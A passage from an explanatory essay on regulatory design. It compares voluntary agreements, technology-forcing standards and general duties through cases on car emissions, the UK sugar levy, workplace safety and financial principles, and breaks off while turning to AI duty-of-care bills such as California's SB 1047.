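The second was a lenient check halfway through. The manufacturers estimated that they would reach 165 to 170 grams in 2003 but insisted that this was not a commitment. The Commission said it would review the agreement and consider a law if they missed that range. They passed easily, reaching 162.5 grams, but steady progress from 186 to 140 would have put them at about 158. Over the next three years, their average fell by less than 3 grams.

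In February 2007 the European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) concluded that the agreement "did not succeed" and announced legislation. European manufacturers averaged 152.3 grams in 2008, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010). They had achieved about three-quarters of the cut they had promised, and roughly a fifth of that reduction came after 2006, when legislation was expected. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers came within 3 grams of their target in 2009. But by then the financial crisis had changed which cars people bought, and European manufacturers' emissions also fell by 7 grams that year.

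The agreement may also have delayed the law. Parliament had asked for limits in 1997, and the regulation did not fully apply until 2015. Nobody can know whether governments would have passed a law in 1998 if the industry had offered nothing.

### A law that carmakers met early on paper

The 2009 regulation set an average target of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, with a higher allowance for manufacturers of heavier cars. This was weaker and later than the Commission's 2007 plan, which had aimed for 120 grams by 2012, with engine technology bringing the average down to 130. The regulation applied to 65% of each manufacturer's sales in 2012 and to all sales from 2015.

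Unlike the 1998 agreement, the law gave each manufacturer its own target and a penalty for missing it. The penalty started at €5 per car for the first gram over the limit and rose to €95 for each gram above 134. A company whose cars still emitted the 2007 average would have owed about €1,280 on every car, when the average car sold for €22,250.

*Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert 2020) studied cars sold in seven European countries from 1998 to 2011. Official emissions fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011. Most manufacturers already met the 2015 target by 2011, and all of them met it by 2014. The fall came from better official ratings for cars of a given size and power. Buyers had not moved to smaller cars, and manufacturers had not started making smaller ones.

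Those ratings came from a laboratory test on a single specially prepared car. A manufacturer could tape up the car's gaps, fit low-resistance tyres and install software that ran the engine differently during the test. Reynaert calls such changes gaming when they improve the rating but not the car's emissions on the road. To measure gaming, he used estimates of real fuel consumption based on drivers' odometer readings and fuel purchases at 22 million filling-station visits.

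The table shows how much emissions fell each year for a car of the same size, weight and power. The figures are averages of Reynaert's yearly estimates for the cars that have both measures.

| Period | In the official test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2007, under the voluntary agreement | 0.9% a year | 0.7% a year |
| 2008–2011, with the law announced or passed but not yet binding | 3.5% a year | 1.5% a year |

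Annual progress sped up by about 2.6 percentage points in the test but only 0.8 on the road. Reynaert concludes that about 70% of the extra improvement was gaming and 30% was real. VoxEU's *The welfare impact of emission standards on the EU automobile market* reports that about 65% of the improvement in test results since the policy began was false. Both figures rely on the same kind of road data, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The average gap between test and road was above 50% for cars from the 2014 model year.

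So the law roughly doubled the pace of improvement on the road, but most of the progress in test results was not real. Under the voluntary agreement, progress in the test and on the road was nearly the same, probably because a company that missed the 1998 target paid nothing and had little reason to cheat. Under the law, each gram could cost a company €95 a car, so taking 10 grams off the test result could save it €950 a car. Officials who judged the two policies by test results alone would have overrated the law.

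National governments were responsible for catching the cheating. Reynaert cites an evaluation for the European Parliament that blamed car-making countries for failing to detect gaming or respond to it in time.

Reynaert also simulated the law's effect on the 2007 car market, to separate it from other changes. Actual emissions fell by 5% in the simulation, against the law's aim of 18%. The allowance for heavier cars, which Germany had lobbied for and which favoured its manufacturers, accounted for part of the shortfall. With the same target for every company, the cut would have been 11%, because manufacturers could have met the target partly by repricing cars to sell more of the cleaner ones. These are rough estimates, because the simulation assumes that the 70/30 split holds for every company and that manufacturers do not introduce new models.

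The table compares the two periods without a simulation to control for other influences. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes the fuel-saving models that appeared in 2008 to record oil prices and new national taxes on CO2 as well as to the coming law. The recession and government payments for scrapping old cars may also have helped, but they cannot explain much if they worked by steering buyers towards smaller cars, since Reynaert's figures hold size, weight and power constant. The law may also have benefited from engine technology that companies had developed under the voluntary agreement.

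### Britain's sugar target and its levy

In 2016 the British government asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in foods that children eat a lot of, such as biscuits, breakfast cereals and chocolate. It announced the soft drinks levy in March 2016 and brought it into force in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay 24 pence a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on drinks with less. Fruit juice and milk-based drinks are exempt. In 2018 the government added packaged milk drinks to the voluntary programme, with a target of cutting their sugar by 20% by 2021.

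The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) gives the results for products bought in shops, weighted by sales:

| Products | What firms faced | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|
| Biscuits, cereals, chocolate and other foods | Voluntary target of a 20% cut | Down 3.5% (2015–2020) |
| Packaged milk drinks | Voluntary target of a 20% cut and the threat of the levy | Down 29.7% (2017–2020) |
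| Soft drinks covered by the levy | Levy from April 2018 | Down 46% (2015–2020) |

The campaign group Sustain says in *Calls for government action as sugar reduction target missed* that the government had warned manufacturers of milk drinks that it would extend the levy to them unless they met the voluntary target. They beat the target a year early, a better result than most of the threats described so far have produced. The threat was unusually specific, because the levy already existed and its rates were public, so a company could work out what it would owe. The companies had also just seen the government impose the levy on soft drinks. In cafés and restaurants, by contrast, the sugar content of milkshakes rose by 12.7%. A levy on manufacturers and importers probably put much less pressure on cafés that mixed their own milkshakes.

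The contrast between foods and soft drinks overstates the levy's advantage. Manufacturers can replace the sugar in a fizzy drink with sweetener and water, whereas sugar makes up much of the bulk of a biscuit or a chocolate bar. Results within the voluntary programme suggest that this matters. Sugar fell by 14.9% in breakfast cereals and 13.5% in yogurts, but by only 0.9% in chocolate. Even cereals missed the 20% target, however, so the difficulty of replacing sugar is unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

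The carmakers faced a voluntary target and then a law, but for food and drink companies the two policies ran at the same time and covered different products. Some firms, such as supermarkets with their own brands, were subject to both. The levy is also not a legal minimum, because a company may keep selling sugary drinks if it pays. The 2020 figures include the first six months of the pandemic, when people bought more food to eat at home. The foods in the programme contained slightly less sugar on average, but the total amount of sugar sold in them rose by 7.1%.

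### Between the announcement and the start date

Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, recorded the sugar content of drinks on the websites of three large supermarkets from September 2015 to February 2019. Just before the announcement, about 52% of the drinks that the levy could affect had more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. The researchers compared the later share with what the earlier trend would have produced:

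| Date | Change in the share of drinks above 5 grams, compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| 50 days after the announcement | None |
| 50 days before the levy started | Down 19.5 percentage points |
| 50 days after it started | Down 30.7 points |
| February 2019 | Down 33.8 points, leaving 15.4% of drinks above 5 grams |

More than half of the fall therefore came before any company owed the levy. Some of the fall may have had other causes. The share of exempt drinks above 5 grams also fell, by about 8 points compared with its earlier trend. Subtracting that would leave a fall of about 26 points for the drinks the levy targeted, with just over half of it before the start date. Supermarkets had been cutting the sugar in their own brands before the announcement. *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK* notes that the government was also running a large publicity campaign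 about sugar.

Scarborough and colleagues counted products rather than sales, so a drink that hardly anyone bought counted as much as a best-seller. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* measured purchases and found that, a year after the levy began, households were buying 42.6% less sugar from drinks in its highest band than expected from earlier trends.

When a levy has become law but not yet taken effect, a firm knows the charge is coming and has time to avoid it. Suppose a company sells 10 million litres a year of a drink in the highest band and expects to sell it for another five years. The levy would cost it £2.4 million a year, or £12 million in total. A new recipe that avoids the levy costs £3 million. If the company thinks there is only a 20% chance of a levy, the recipe saves it an expected £2.4 million, so it keeps the old one. Once the levy is certain, the recipe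 is worth buying. If the levy had applied at once and the recipe took two years to develop, the company would have paid £4.8 million in the meantime with no reduction in sugar.

The government announced the soft drinks levy in a budget but did not confirm the rates until February 2017, so companies were not completely certain at first. Scarborough and colleagues report that sugar fell slowly at first and quickly just before the levy began. Growing certainty may explain some of this, but a company also gains nothing by changing its recipe before it has to, and it risks annoying customers who like the old one. An announced start date is therefore likely to bring early effort mainly when a firm needs the time, and a firm that can comply quickly will probably wait until just before the deadline.

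Cars take years to design, so their manufacturers had more reason to start early. Reynaert estimates that on-road emissions for a car of the same size, weight and power fell by 0.9% in 2008, when the regulation was still a proposal, and by an average of 1.7% a year from 2009 to 2011, after it had passed. This fits the idea that companies make more effort once a rule is certain. However, each yearly estimate could easily be wrong by half a percentage point or more, and companies may have made the design decisions behind the later gains while the law was still pending. Manufacturers met the 2015 target quickly, but this is less impressive than it looks, because preparing a car for a test takes much less time than redesigning its engine.

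After the levy took effect, many drinks bunched at 4.5 to 5 grams, just below the threshold. By then, supermarkets had brought all but 6.9% of their own-brand drinks under 5 grams, and they made little further progress. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, which follows one large supermarket until March 2020, finds that the share of drinks under the threshold kept rising gradually. The rise does not show that companies went beyond what the levy rewarded, because a drink at 4.9 grams counts the same as one with no sugar.

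Scarborough and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold gradually, as Britain had done with its salt targets. The car regulation took a similar approach from the beginning, setting a target of 95 grams for 2020 as well as the 130-gram limit.

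## Standards that demand technology not yet in use

Firms largely knew how to make the improvements that the European car law and the British sugar levy called for. In 1970 the US Congress required an improvement that no carmaker could yet achieve, which makes the law a counterexample to the common objection that statutes only write down what firms already do. Carmakers missed its deadlines by years and Congress weakened part of it, but by 1981 new cars contained equipment that no car on sale in 1970 had.

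### The Clean Air Act of 1970

Until then, under laws of 1965 and 1967, federal officials could set only emission limits that existing technology could meet, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Cir. 1973). Carmakers therefore had little reason to improve the technology. In 1961 they voluntarily fitted cars sold in California with a device to reduce crankcase fumes. But they did not actively develop other controls, according to *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007). In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls.

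On December 31, 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that cars of the 1975 model year emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90% from their 1971 level by 1976. The EPA converted these percentages into limits in grams per mile and prescribed a test for measuring emissions. Lee Iacocca of Ford and other executives warned that the requirement could halt car production and do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

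Congress had included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could suspend the 1975 limits for a year, but only if all of the following were true:

- the delay was essential to the public interest or to public health;
- the company had made every good-faith effort to comply;
- the company had shown that the technology was not available in time;
- the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, had not found otherwise.

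Five companies, including General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler, applied for a delay in the spring of 1972. The EPA had test results from about 500 cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which cars had to stay within them. The Academy had concluded that the technology was not yet available. But it thought the larger companies might comply if, among other things, they could replace worn-out catalysts and drivers could buy low-lead fuel, since lead ruins catalysts. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, adjusted the test figures for these and other factors, predicted that the companies could probably comply, and refused the delay.

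The companies sued. The court rejected their argument that the technology had to exist already, since engineers could keep improving it during the two years before production. The court declined to order a suspension itself, according to ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a legal digest, but it sent the decision back to the EPA. The EPA reconsidered the decision in *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), and that year easier interim limits replaced the 90% cut for 1975 cars.

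Even the interim limits led carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter. The converter passes exhaust over a thin layer of metals such as platinum, which turns hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. The three-way version, introduced in 1981, also breaks down nitrogen oxides and needs electronics to keep the air-fuel mixture within a narrow range.

In June 1975 President Gerald Ford asked Congress to keep the existing limits until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb, Administrator of the Federal Energy Administration* (1975). Congress set new dates in 1977.

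| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 law (grams per mile) | Original model year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | Same limit from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Same limit from 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 from 1981; a further 60% cut, to about 0.4, from 1994 |

The carmakers were wrong that the limits would stop them from making cars. The EPA later estimated that the 90% cuts added about $750 to the cost of each car. But the carmakers may have been right that the deadline was too early, because only one car passed in 1972, and they had to mass-produce millions that would still pass after 50,000 miles.

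### Evidence from patents

To test whether the law prompted new work, Lee and colleagues counted successful US patent applications for car emission controls. They found 2,098 between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, when California and then Congress began to tighten the limits again.

Lee and colleagues measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the control equipment on each car. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the two most demanding laws, and the association was stronger in the first period. The total number of car patents did not explain the pattern, so it did not just reflect a general rise in car innovation. Both carmakers and their suppliers patented more.

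Every company selling cars in America faced the same law, so there is no unregulated group to compare them with. Public alarm about smog could have encouraged both the law and the research, but it seems unlikely to explain much of the surge, since people had worried about smog throughout the 1960s and the industry had done little about it.

The fall in patents after the mid-1970s has two possible explanations. Lee and colleagues think the 1977 delay may have reduced firms' effort. They also say the industry may have already invented the three-way converter by then but doubted that it could perfect it in time, in which case there was less left to patent. Patenting had started to fall before Congress acted, which fits the second explanation somewhat better, but carmakers had already won one delay and could reasonably expect another.

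This case is mixed evidence on whether statutes work better than threats. The 90% limits were law throughout the 1970s but bound no one until 1980. Parson (2011), in *Environmental Regulation and Technological Innovation*, a set of slides summarising five case histories, attributes the good progress by about 1980 to interim standards and sustained threats. He also says that threats made before a law passes sometimes motivate companies better than enacted requirements do. The slides give little supporting detail, and American carmakers in the 1960s are a poor example of this. The 1970 law seems to have worked partly as a threat, but a much more effective one than talk had been, because the companies now had a numerical limit, a deadline and the burden of asking for more time.

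### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) went further and required the largest carmakers to sell cars with no emissions at all. These were to make up 2% of their sales by 1998, 5% by 2001 and 10% by 2003. Wesseling (2015), in *Strategies of Incumbent Car Manufacturers in Sustainability Transitions*, records how CARB changed the mandate:

| Year | What CARB did |
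|---|---|
| 1996 | Dropped the 1998 and 2001 targets but kept 10% for 2003; carmakers agreed to put 3,750 demonstration electric cars on the road by 2001 |
| 1998 | Let very clean petrol cars meet part of the requirement |
| 2001 | Let hybrids meet part of it |
| 2003 | After lawsuits by GM and DaimlerChrysler, delayed the requirement by two years and let companies comply with a few hydrogen cars instead of many electric ones |
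| 2008 | Let plug-in hybrids meet part of it |
| 2012 | Raised the requirement for the first time and stopped counting petrol cars |

In 1990, GM showed an electric concept car and announced plans to produce it. After CARB adopted the mandate that year, GM dropped its original plan, built no more than 842 electric cars to comply, and cited its inability to sell more as a reason to scrap the rule. Toyota marketed 320 electric cars and reportedly declined to meet higher demand. A regulator who judged what was possible by sales would have been misled, because the companies controlled the supply.

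Carmakers also found cheap ways to comply. GM leased out 5,000 "neighbourhood electric vehicles" for free, and Chrysler sold thousands. Wesseling calls these vehicles essentially glorified golf carts. In 2003 CARB tried to stop companies from relying on them.

The mandate did affect research. In the 1990s, carmakers subject to its full requirements developed significantly stronger technical capabilities in electric cars than their rivals, as measured by patents, but did not sell significantly more electric cars. This comparison is better evidence than the American patent totals of the 1970s because some carmakers were outside the rule. It is still imperfect because CARB chose the companies by size, and large companies tend to do more research anyway.

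Wesseling also sorted the comments carmakers submitted on the mandate by whether they opposed it, tried to slow it down, tried to reshape it, or supported it. The table includes only the opposing and supporting comments.

| Company | Comments, 2000–2006 | Opposed | Supported | Comments, 2007–2013 | Opposed | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 90 | 84% | 0% | 28 | 18% | 11% |
| Chrysler | 45 | 49% | 2% | 39 | 17% | 11% |
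| Toyota | 55 | 49% | 4% | 54 | 19% | 50% |
| Nissan | 6 | 17% | 17% | 31 | 0% | 97% |

Companies generally became friendlier to the mandate once they had products to sell under it. Nissan launched its electric Leaf in late 2010 and had sold 100,000 worldwide by January 2014. GM, which had sued over the mandate, sold more than 70,000 plug-in hybrids and lobbied for rules that favoured them. Chrysler also became less hostile, but without innovating more. Wesseling suggests that its hostility eased because the government had bailed it out.

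It is hard to say how much of this the mandate caused. In *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, a review for policymakers, Hart (2018) calls the mandate a good example of overreach that prompted a decade of lobbying and litigation but little vehicle development. That is a fair description of the 1990s. The Leaf came 20 years after the mandate began, and Wesseling attributes much of carmakers' change of attitude to competition between them. But companies that had done the research in the 1990s were better placed to compete when the market improved.

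Carmakers' support did not last either. In December 2017 they were again testifying against the mandate, according to The Truth About Cars' *Automakers Formally Take Aim at California's Zero-emission Vehicle Mandate* (2017). California planned to phase out sales of new petrol cars by 2035, but in May 2025 Congress withdrew the federal permission that the plan depended on, using its power to cancel agency rules. Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the move towards clean cars has outlived the mandate. It appeared nine months after the vote, too soon to know whether it is right, because carmakers plan new models years ahead.

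### What makes a demanding standard work

Hart lists 12 conditions that make firms more likely to respond to regulation by innovating, and stresses that none guarantees it. The car cases, along with others Parson studied, suggest four things matter most: a target officials can measure, a penalty they would actually impose, a rival or supplier able to comply, and a way to grant more time without abandoning the standard.

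In 1971 anyone with a catalyst and the EPA's test procedure could check whether a car emitted less than 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. California's target was also measurable, but CARB's credits let companies meet it with vehicles that did little to advance the technology.

Hart and Parson write about pollution and other environmental hazards, and neither claims that AI safety meets these conditions. The closest evidence on AI concerns measurement. Stanford Law School found that SB 53 mainly yields disclosure of intent. A legislature that wanted to require a 90% cut in catastrophic risk from AI would first need a way to measure that risk.

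Parson argues that nobody believed the government would impose the penalty in the 1970 law, because it would have shut down the car industry. Suppose that complying costs $750 a car, the penalty for not complying is $10,000 a car, and a company thinks there is a 5% chance the government will impose it. The expected penalty is $500, so the company is better off not complying. If the penalty were $1,000 with a 90% chance of being imposed, the expected penalty would be $900, and the company would be better off complying.

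According to *Regulator credibility*, Gerard and Lave (2005) suggest in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* that Chrysler may not have invested in the research because it believed that regulators would not enforce the act, since Congress had limited the EPA's options. Yet GM and Ford invested heavily under the same penalty. They may have been less sure that the government would back down, or they may have had more sales over which to spread the cost. Lee and colleagues found that carmakers with a larger market share patented more.

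Parson's best example of a credible threat comes from factories that used vinyl chloride, a chemical for making plastic. In 1974, after several workers had died, companies said they could not cut exposure from 500 parts per million to between 1 and 5, and then quickly did so. The alternative was to make workers wear respirators, which clearly worked but were hated, and which the government could require without closing any factories. Parson thinks the companies probably believed the cuts were infeasible, so a regulator should not treat even a sincere claim of infeasibility as proof.

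The threat to enforce a standard is more credible when a rival or supplier can comply. If every carmaker had failed in 1975, the government would have had to choose between closing the industry and granting a delay. If one had succeeded, a threat to ban the other companies' cars would have been much more realistic, because buyers would still have had cars to buy. In the example above, if a rival's success raised the chance of the 10,000 penalty from 5% to 20%, the expected cost of failing would rise from 500 to 2,000. Companies that expect to fail therefore have a reason to want their rivals to fail too.

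Outsiders don't share that interest. Catalyst and reactor makers, which the EPA had subpoenaed, supplied 116 of the 500 test cars in 1972. Honda met the 1975 limits with a different engine design. A firm that is ahead may even ask for stricter rules, as the appliance maker Whirlpool did after innovating (Puller, 2006, *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*).

One leader may not be enough. When scientists found dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, in rivers near American pulp mills in 1985, the industry quickly committed to substantial cuts but resisted going further. It treated each leading mill as a special case whose results others could not match. The final rule in 1998 was close to what the industry had proposed, and more than 80% of the industry already complied. Forestalling softened the rule and brought real cuts years before it was final, but the resulting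 standard mostly confirmed existing practice.

A regulator that demands something that may be impossible must be able to relax the demand if it is. Parson says that this requires a way to tell honest failure from foot-dragging. The 1970 law did this fairly well. A suspension lasted a year at most, the company had to prove its case, and the interim limits were still strict enough to get carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter. The applications for suspensions also gave officials information they had lacked. According to *Establishing the State of the Art*, a business history paper, the settlement of the 1969 lawsuit barred carmakers from sharing emissions research, so nobody knew how far the technology had advanced until the EPA's hearings between 1972 and 1975.

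Exemptions can also become permanent. Under the international agreement that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, users of the pesticide methyl bromide could apply for "critical-use" exemptions of up to 35% of their previous use. Parson describes 20 years of deadlock in both policy and innovation, although he considers the technical problem easier than the one already solved for other ozone-depleting chemicals. Users were confident they could keep the pesticide, so they had no urgent reason to look for a substitute.

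Extending a deadline for everyone also penalizes the companies that were ready on time. Suppose two carmakers must add equipment costing 750 to each car by a deadline, and only one does. If the regulator gives both another two years, the late company can undercut the other by 750 a car. If it instead charges the late company 1,000 for each car that fails the standard, neither company has to close, and being late still costs more than complying. Parson sees this as a reason to put a price on pollution rather than set an absolute limit. California's mandate came to work in a similar way, because companies could trade credits. GM and Chrysler bought theirs from Tesla, which made only electric cars and wanted the requirement to be stricter.

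## General duties and broad principles

A technology-forcing standard needs a target that officials can measure. If they cannot name one, a legislature can pass a law that is binding immediately but leaves inspectors and courts to decide case by case what it requires. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) classifies safety rules by whether they prescribe means or ends and whether they address one cause of harm or the whole problem. The industrial examples below come from its chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*. The AI examples are illustrations.

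| Type of rule | Industrial example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive (means, one cause) | Install a particular type of valve | Encrypt the stored files that make up a model |
| Performance-based (ends, one cause) | Keep sulphur dioxide below a limit | Block a set share of dangerous requests in a standard test |
| Management-based (means, whole problem) | Run a safety management programme | Write and follow a safety framework |
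| General duty (ends, whole problem) | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards | Take reasonable care to avoid a catastrophe |

Under a general duty, as under a regulatory threat, a firm cannot look up how much effort will be enough. But unlike a threat, the duty stays in force when officials lose interest.

### The American general duty clause

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires American employers to follow detailed standards, and its general duty clause covers dangers that no standard addresses. Workplaces must be free of "recognized hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm". For a citation to survive an appeal, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must prove that:

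1. a condition at the workplace exposed employees to a hazard;
2. the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
3. the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm;
4. the employer had a feasible way to remove it or materially reduce it.

The fourth element comes from *National Realty* (1973), a federal appeals court case about a foreman who died while riding on the running board of a loader. The court threw out the citation because the government had not shown what more the company should have done to prevent such rides. The clause is therefore weakest where the remedy is uncertain. In 2019 the commission that hears OSHA appeals dismissed a citation over a roofer who collapsed in the heat and died, partly because OSHA had not proved that a feasible measure would have materially reduced the danger.

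OSHA can still apply the general duty clause to an industry that has no specific rules. It cited SeaWorld under the clause after an orca killed a trainer at the company's Florida park in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the citation in 2014. SeaWorld had already ordered staff to keep their distance from that whale, which the court took as a sign that the company recognised the danger. The penalty was only $7,000, and SeaWorld had taken its trainers out of the water straight after the death, so the clause's main effect was to make it hard for the company to send them back.

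The case also shows a drawback. If a firm's own precautions help to prove that it recognised a hazard, its lawyers may advise it to write less down. It is hard to say how often this happens. The National Academies criticise claims about the merits of different types of rule as too often anecdotal, and this is also true of claims about the general duty clause.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

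Britain's safety system centres on an open-ended duty. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and other people the work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". A breach is a crime, and the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a machine will run for 20 years, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do £2 million of harm. The expected harm is £40,000, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending up to that amount on a guard. Employers must spend more than this if necessary, but the law sets no ratio. At a public inquiry into a nuclear power station in the 1980s,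 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers and up to ten for high risks to the public. At a factor of three, the employer would have to fit a guard costing up to £120,000.

According to the HSE, deaths among employees fell by about three-quarters between 1974 and 2007. The Act does not explain the whole fall, because deaths had been falling before it and many people moved out of mining and heavy industry over the same period. Still, Parliament did not need to rewrite the duty each time a safer machine came on the market, because employers could not justify leaving out a precaution once it became cheap.

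The best-known evidence on paperwork is a 2011 review for the government by Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management. He saw no case for radically changing the law, but he found that consultants and other third parties were encouraging businesses to produce unnecessary documents and to do more than the law required. So fear of an undefined duty did raise effort, but some of that effort went into paperwork that protected the employer rather than the worker.

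British regulators add other requirements to the general duty. Offshore oil operators must set out their risks and precautions in a "safety case", and the National Academies note that operators must also follow specific rules for dangers that engineers understand well. Their study found such mixtures in all four countries it examined.

### Financial supervision by principles

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator from 2001 to 2013, had thousands of pages of rules and 11 short principles. Before 2008 it was relying more and more on the principles, one of which required firms to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly.

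Principles let the FSA punish conduct that no detailed rule prohibited. In 2005 it made Citigroup pay almost £14 million over a trading strategy in which the bank's London desk sold a huge volume of government bonds within seconds and then bought some back more cheaply. The FSA relied on its principles requiring firms to act with skill and care and to control their risks.

The principles did much less to prevent harm. For years lenders sold payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments if a borrower falls ill or loses a job, to many people who could never have claimed on it. The fairness principle applied throughout the FSA's time. When the FSA later told firms to apply its principles in handling complaints, the banks went to court, arguing that it could not use them to demand more than its detailed sales rules did. They lost in 2011, and the industry eventually paid about £38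 billion in compensation. The ruling meant that a firm could not treat the detailed rules as a ceiling on what it owed, but the banks learned this only after they had sold the policies.

The collapse of the mortgage lender Northern Rock in 2007 did the most damage to the FSA's principles-based approach. In 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". But poor supervision also played a part, as it did in the American programme for investment banks. The FSA's internal review had already found that it supervised Northern Rock poorly, and a regulator that rarely looks at a bank would not have enforced precise rules either.

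Its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), nonetheless introduced another broad principle, the Consumer Duty, in July 2023. The duty requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Unlike the older fairness principle, it sets out the areas to consider (products, price, customers' understanding and support) and requires firms to monitor results and report to their board at least once a year.

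Some firms have changed their practices as well as their documents. In 2023 the wealth manager St James's Place, which now had to show that its charges were fair value, announced that it would scrap most of its exit fees. The FCA had estimated that firms would spend between about £0.7 billion and £2.4 billion preparing for the Consumer Duty, much of it on reviews and records. In 2025 the FCA dropped its expectation that every board appoint a champion for the duty. It is too early to say whether customers have gained more than firms have spent.

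### Rules that require a plan

There is better evidence on management-based rules than on general duties, because some American states adopted them and others did not.

In the 1990s, 14 states required factories to plan how they would prevent toxic pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Plants that had to plan took more steps to prevent pollution at source and reduced their toxic releases by more. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller), the final report of the research project that included Bennear's study, puts the difference at 30%. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) puts it at nearly 60,000 pounds per plant. This is a large effect for laws that did not require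 any plant to cut its releases.

The difference was no longer detectable about six years after a state adopted its planning law. The most likely reason is that planning helps managers find savings they had overlooked, such as a solvent they could reuse, and these savings eventually run out. Coglianese and Nash report that many experts at a Harvard conference thought the biggest improvements needed large investments or a change of business strategy, and doubted that a planning rule could bring these about.

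Some of the reported reduction may also not reflect lower releases. A plant reports a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. Suppose it releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals, then uses slightly less of one and falls below the threshold. Its reported total halves, though it may be releasing almost as much as before. Stavins and Miller estimate that this could explain up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts, which had a planning law. It would exaggerate Bennear's result only if plants in states with planning laws fell below reporting thresholds more often than plants elsewhere, which is plausible if doing so also exempted them from planning. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, notes that monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

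Other evidence on management rules is mixed. Of the four studies Coglianese and Nash summarise, Bennear's found the clearest gain. A study of the metal finishers' voluntary scheme found that many of the improvements came before the scheme began. Another found that enforcement actions played a major part in the clean-up of the Charles River in Boston. Some participants warned that firms may just go through the motions without adequate incentives. Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, later described the gains from flexible rules as marginal and at times only potential.

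Paperwork does take up managers' time, but it may take less than critics suggest. One conference participant estimated that the federal rule on chemical accidents took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year. That would be less than seven hours a year for each of the roughly 15,000 chemical facilities in a study presented at the same conference.

### How much vagueness helps

How vague an open duty is partly determines whether firms make more effort under it than under a fixed number. Suppose again that x units of effort cost a firm x squared, and that falling short of the law would cost it 150 on average, allowing for the chance that nobody brings a case.

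| What the law requires | Units the firm chooses |
|---|---|
| Exactly 8 units | 8 |
| A court will settle on something between 6 and 10, all equally likely | 10 |
| A court will settle on something between 0 and 16, all equally likely | 4.7 |

When a firm is slightly uncertain about what a rule requires, it goes to the top of the range of possible requirements, because each extra unit of safety effort removes a large part of the risk of falling short. When the firm is very uncertain, each extra unit reduces that risk only slightly, so it does less than a fixed rule with the same average requirement would demand. The legal economists Richard Craswell and John Calfee set out the general argument in 1986.

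This fits the cases above reasonably well. British employers knew roughly what good practice was because inspectors and trade bodies had published plenty of guidance, and many did more than they had to. Guidance can therefore strengthen a general duty, but if it becomes so exact that firms can aim for a single number, the extra effort disappears.

### A duty of care for AI developers

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed a general duty on developers of frontier models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. According to *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, these developers would have had to take reasonable care not to produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks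 on critical infrastructure.

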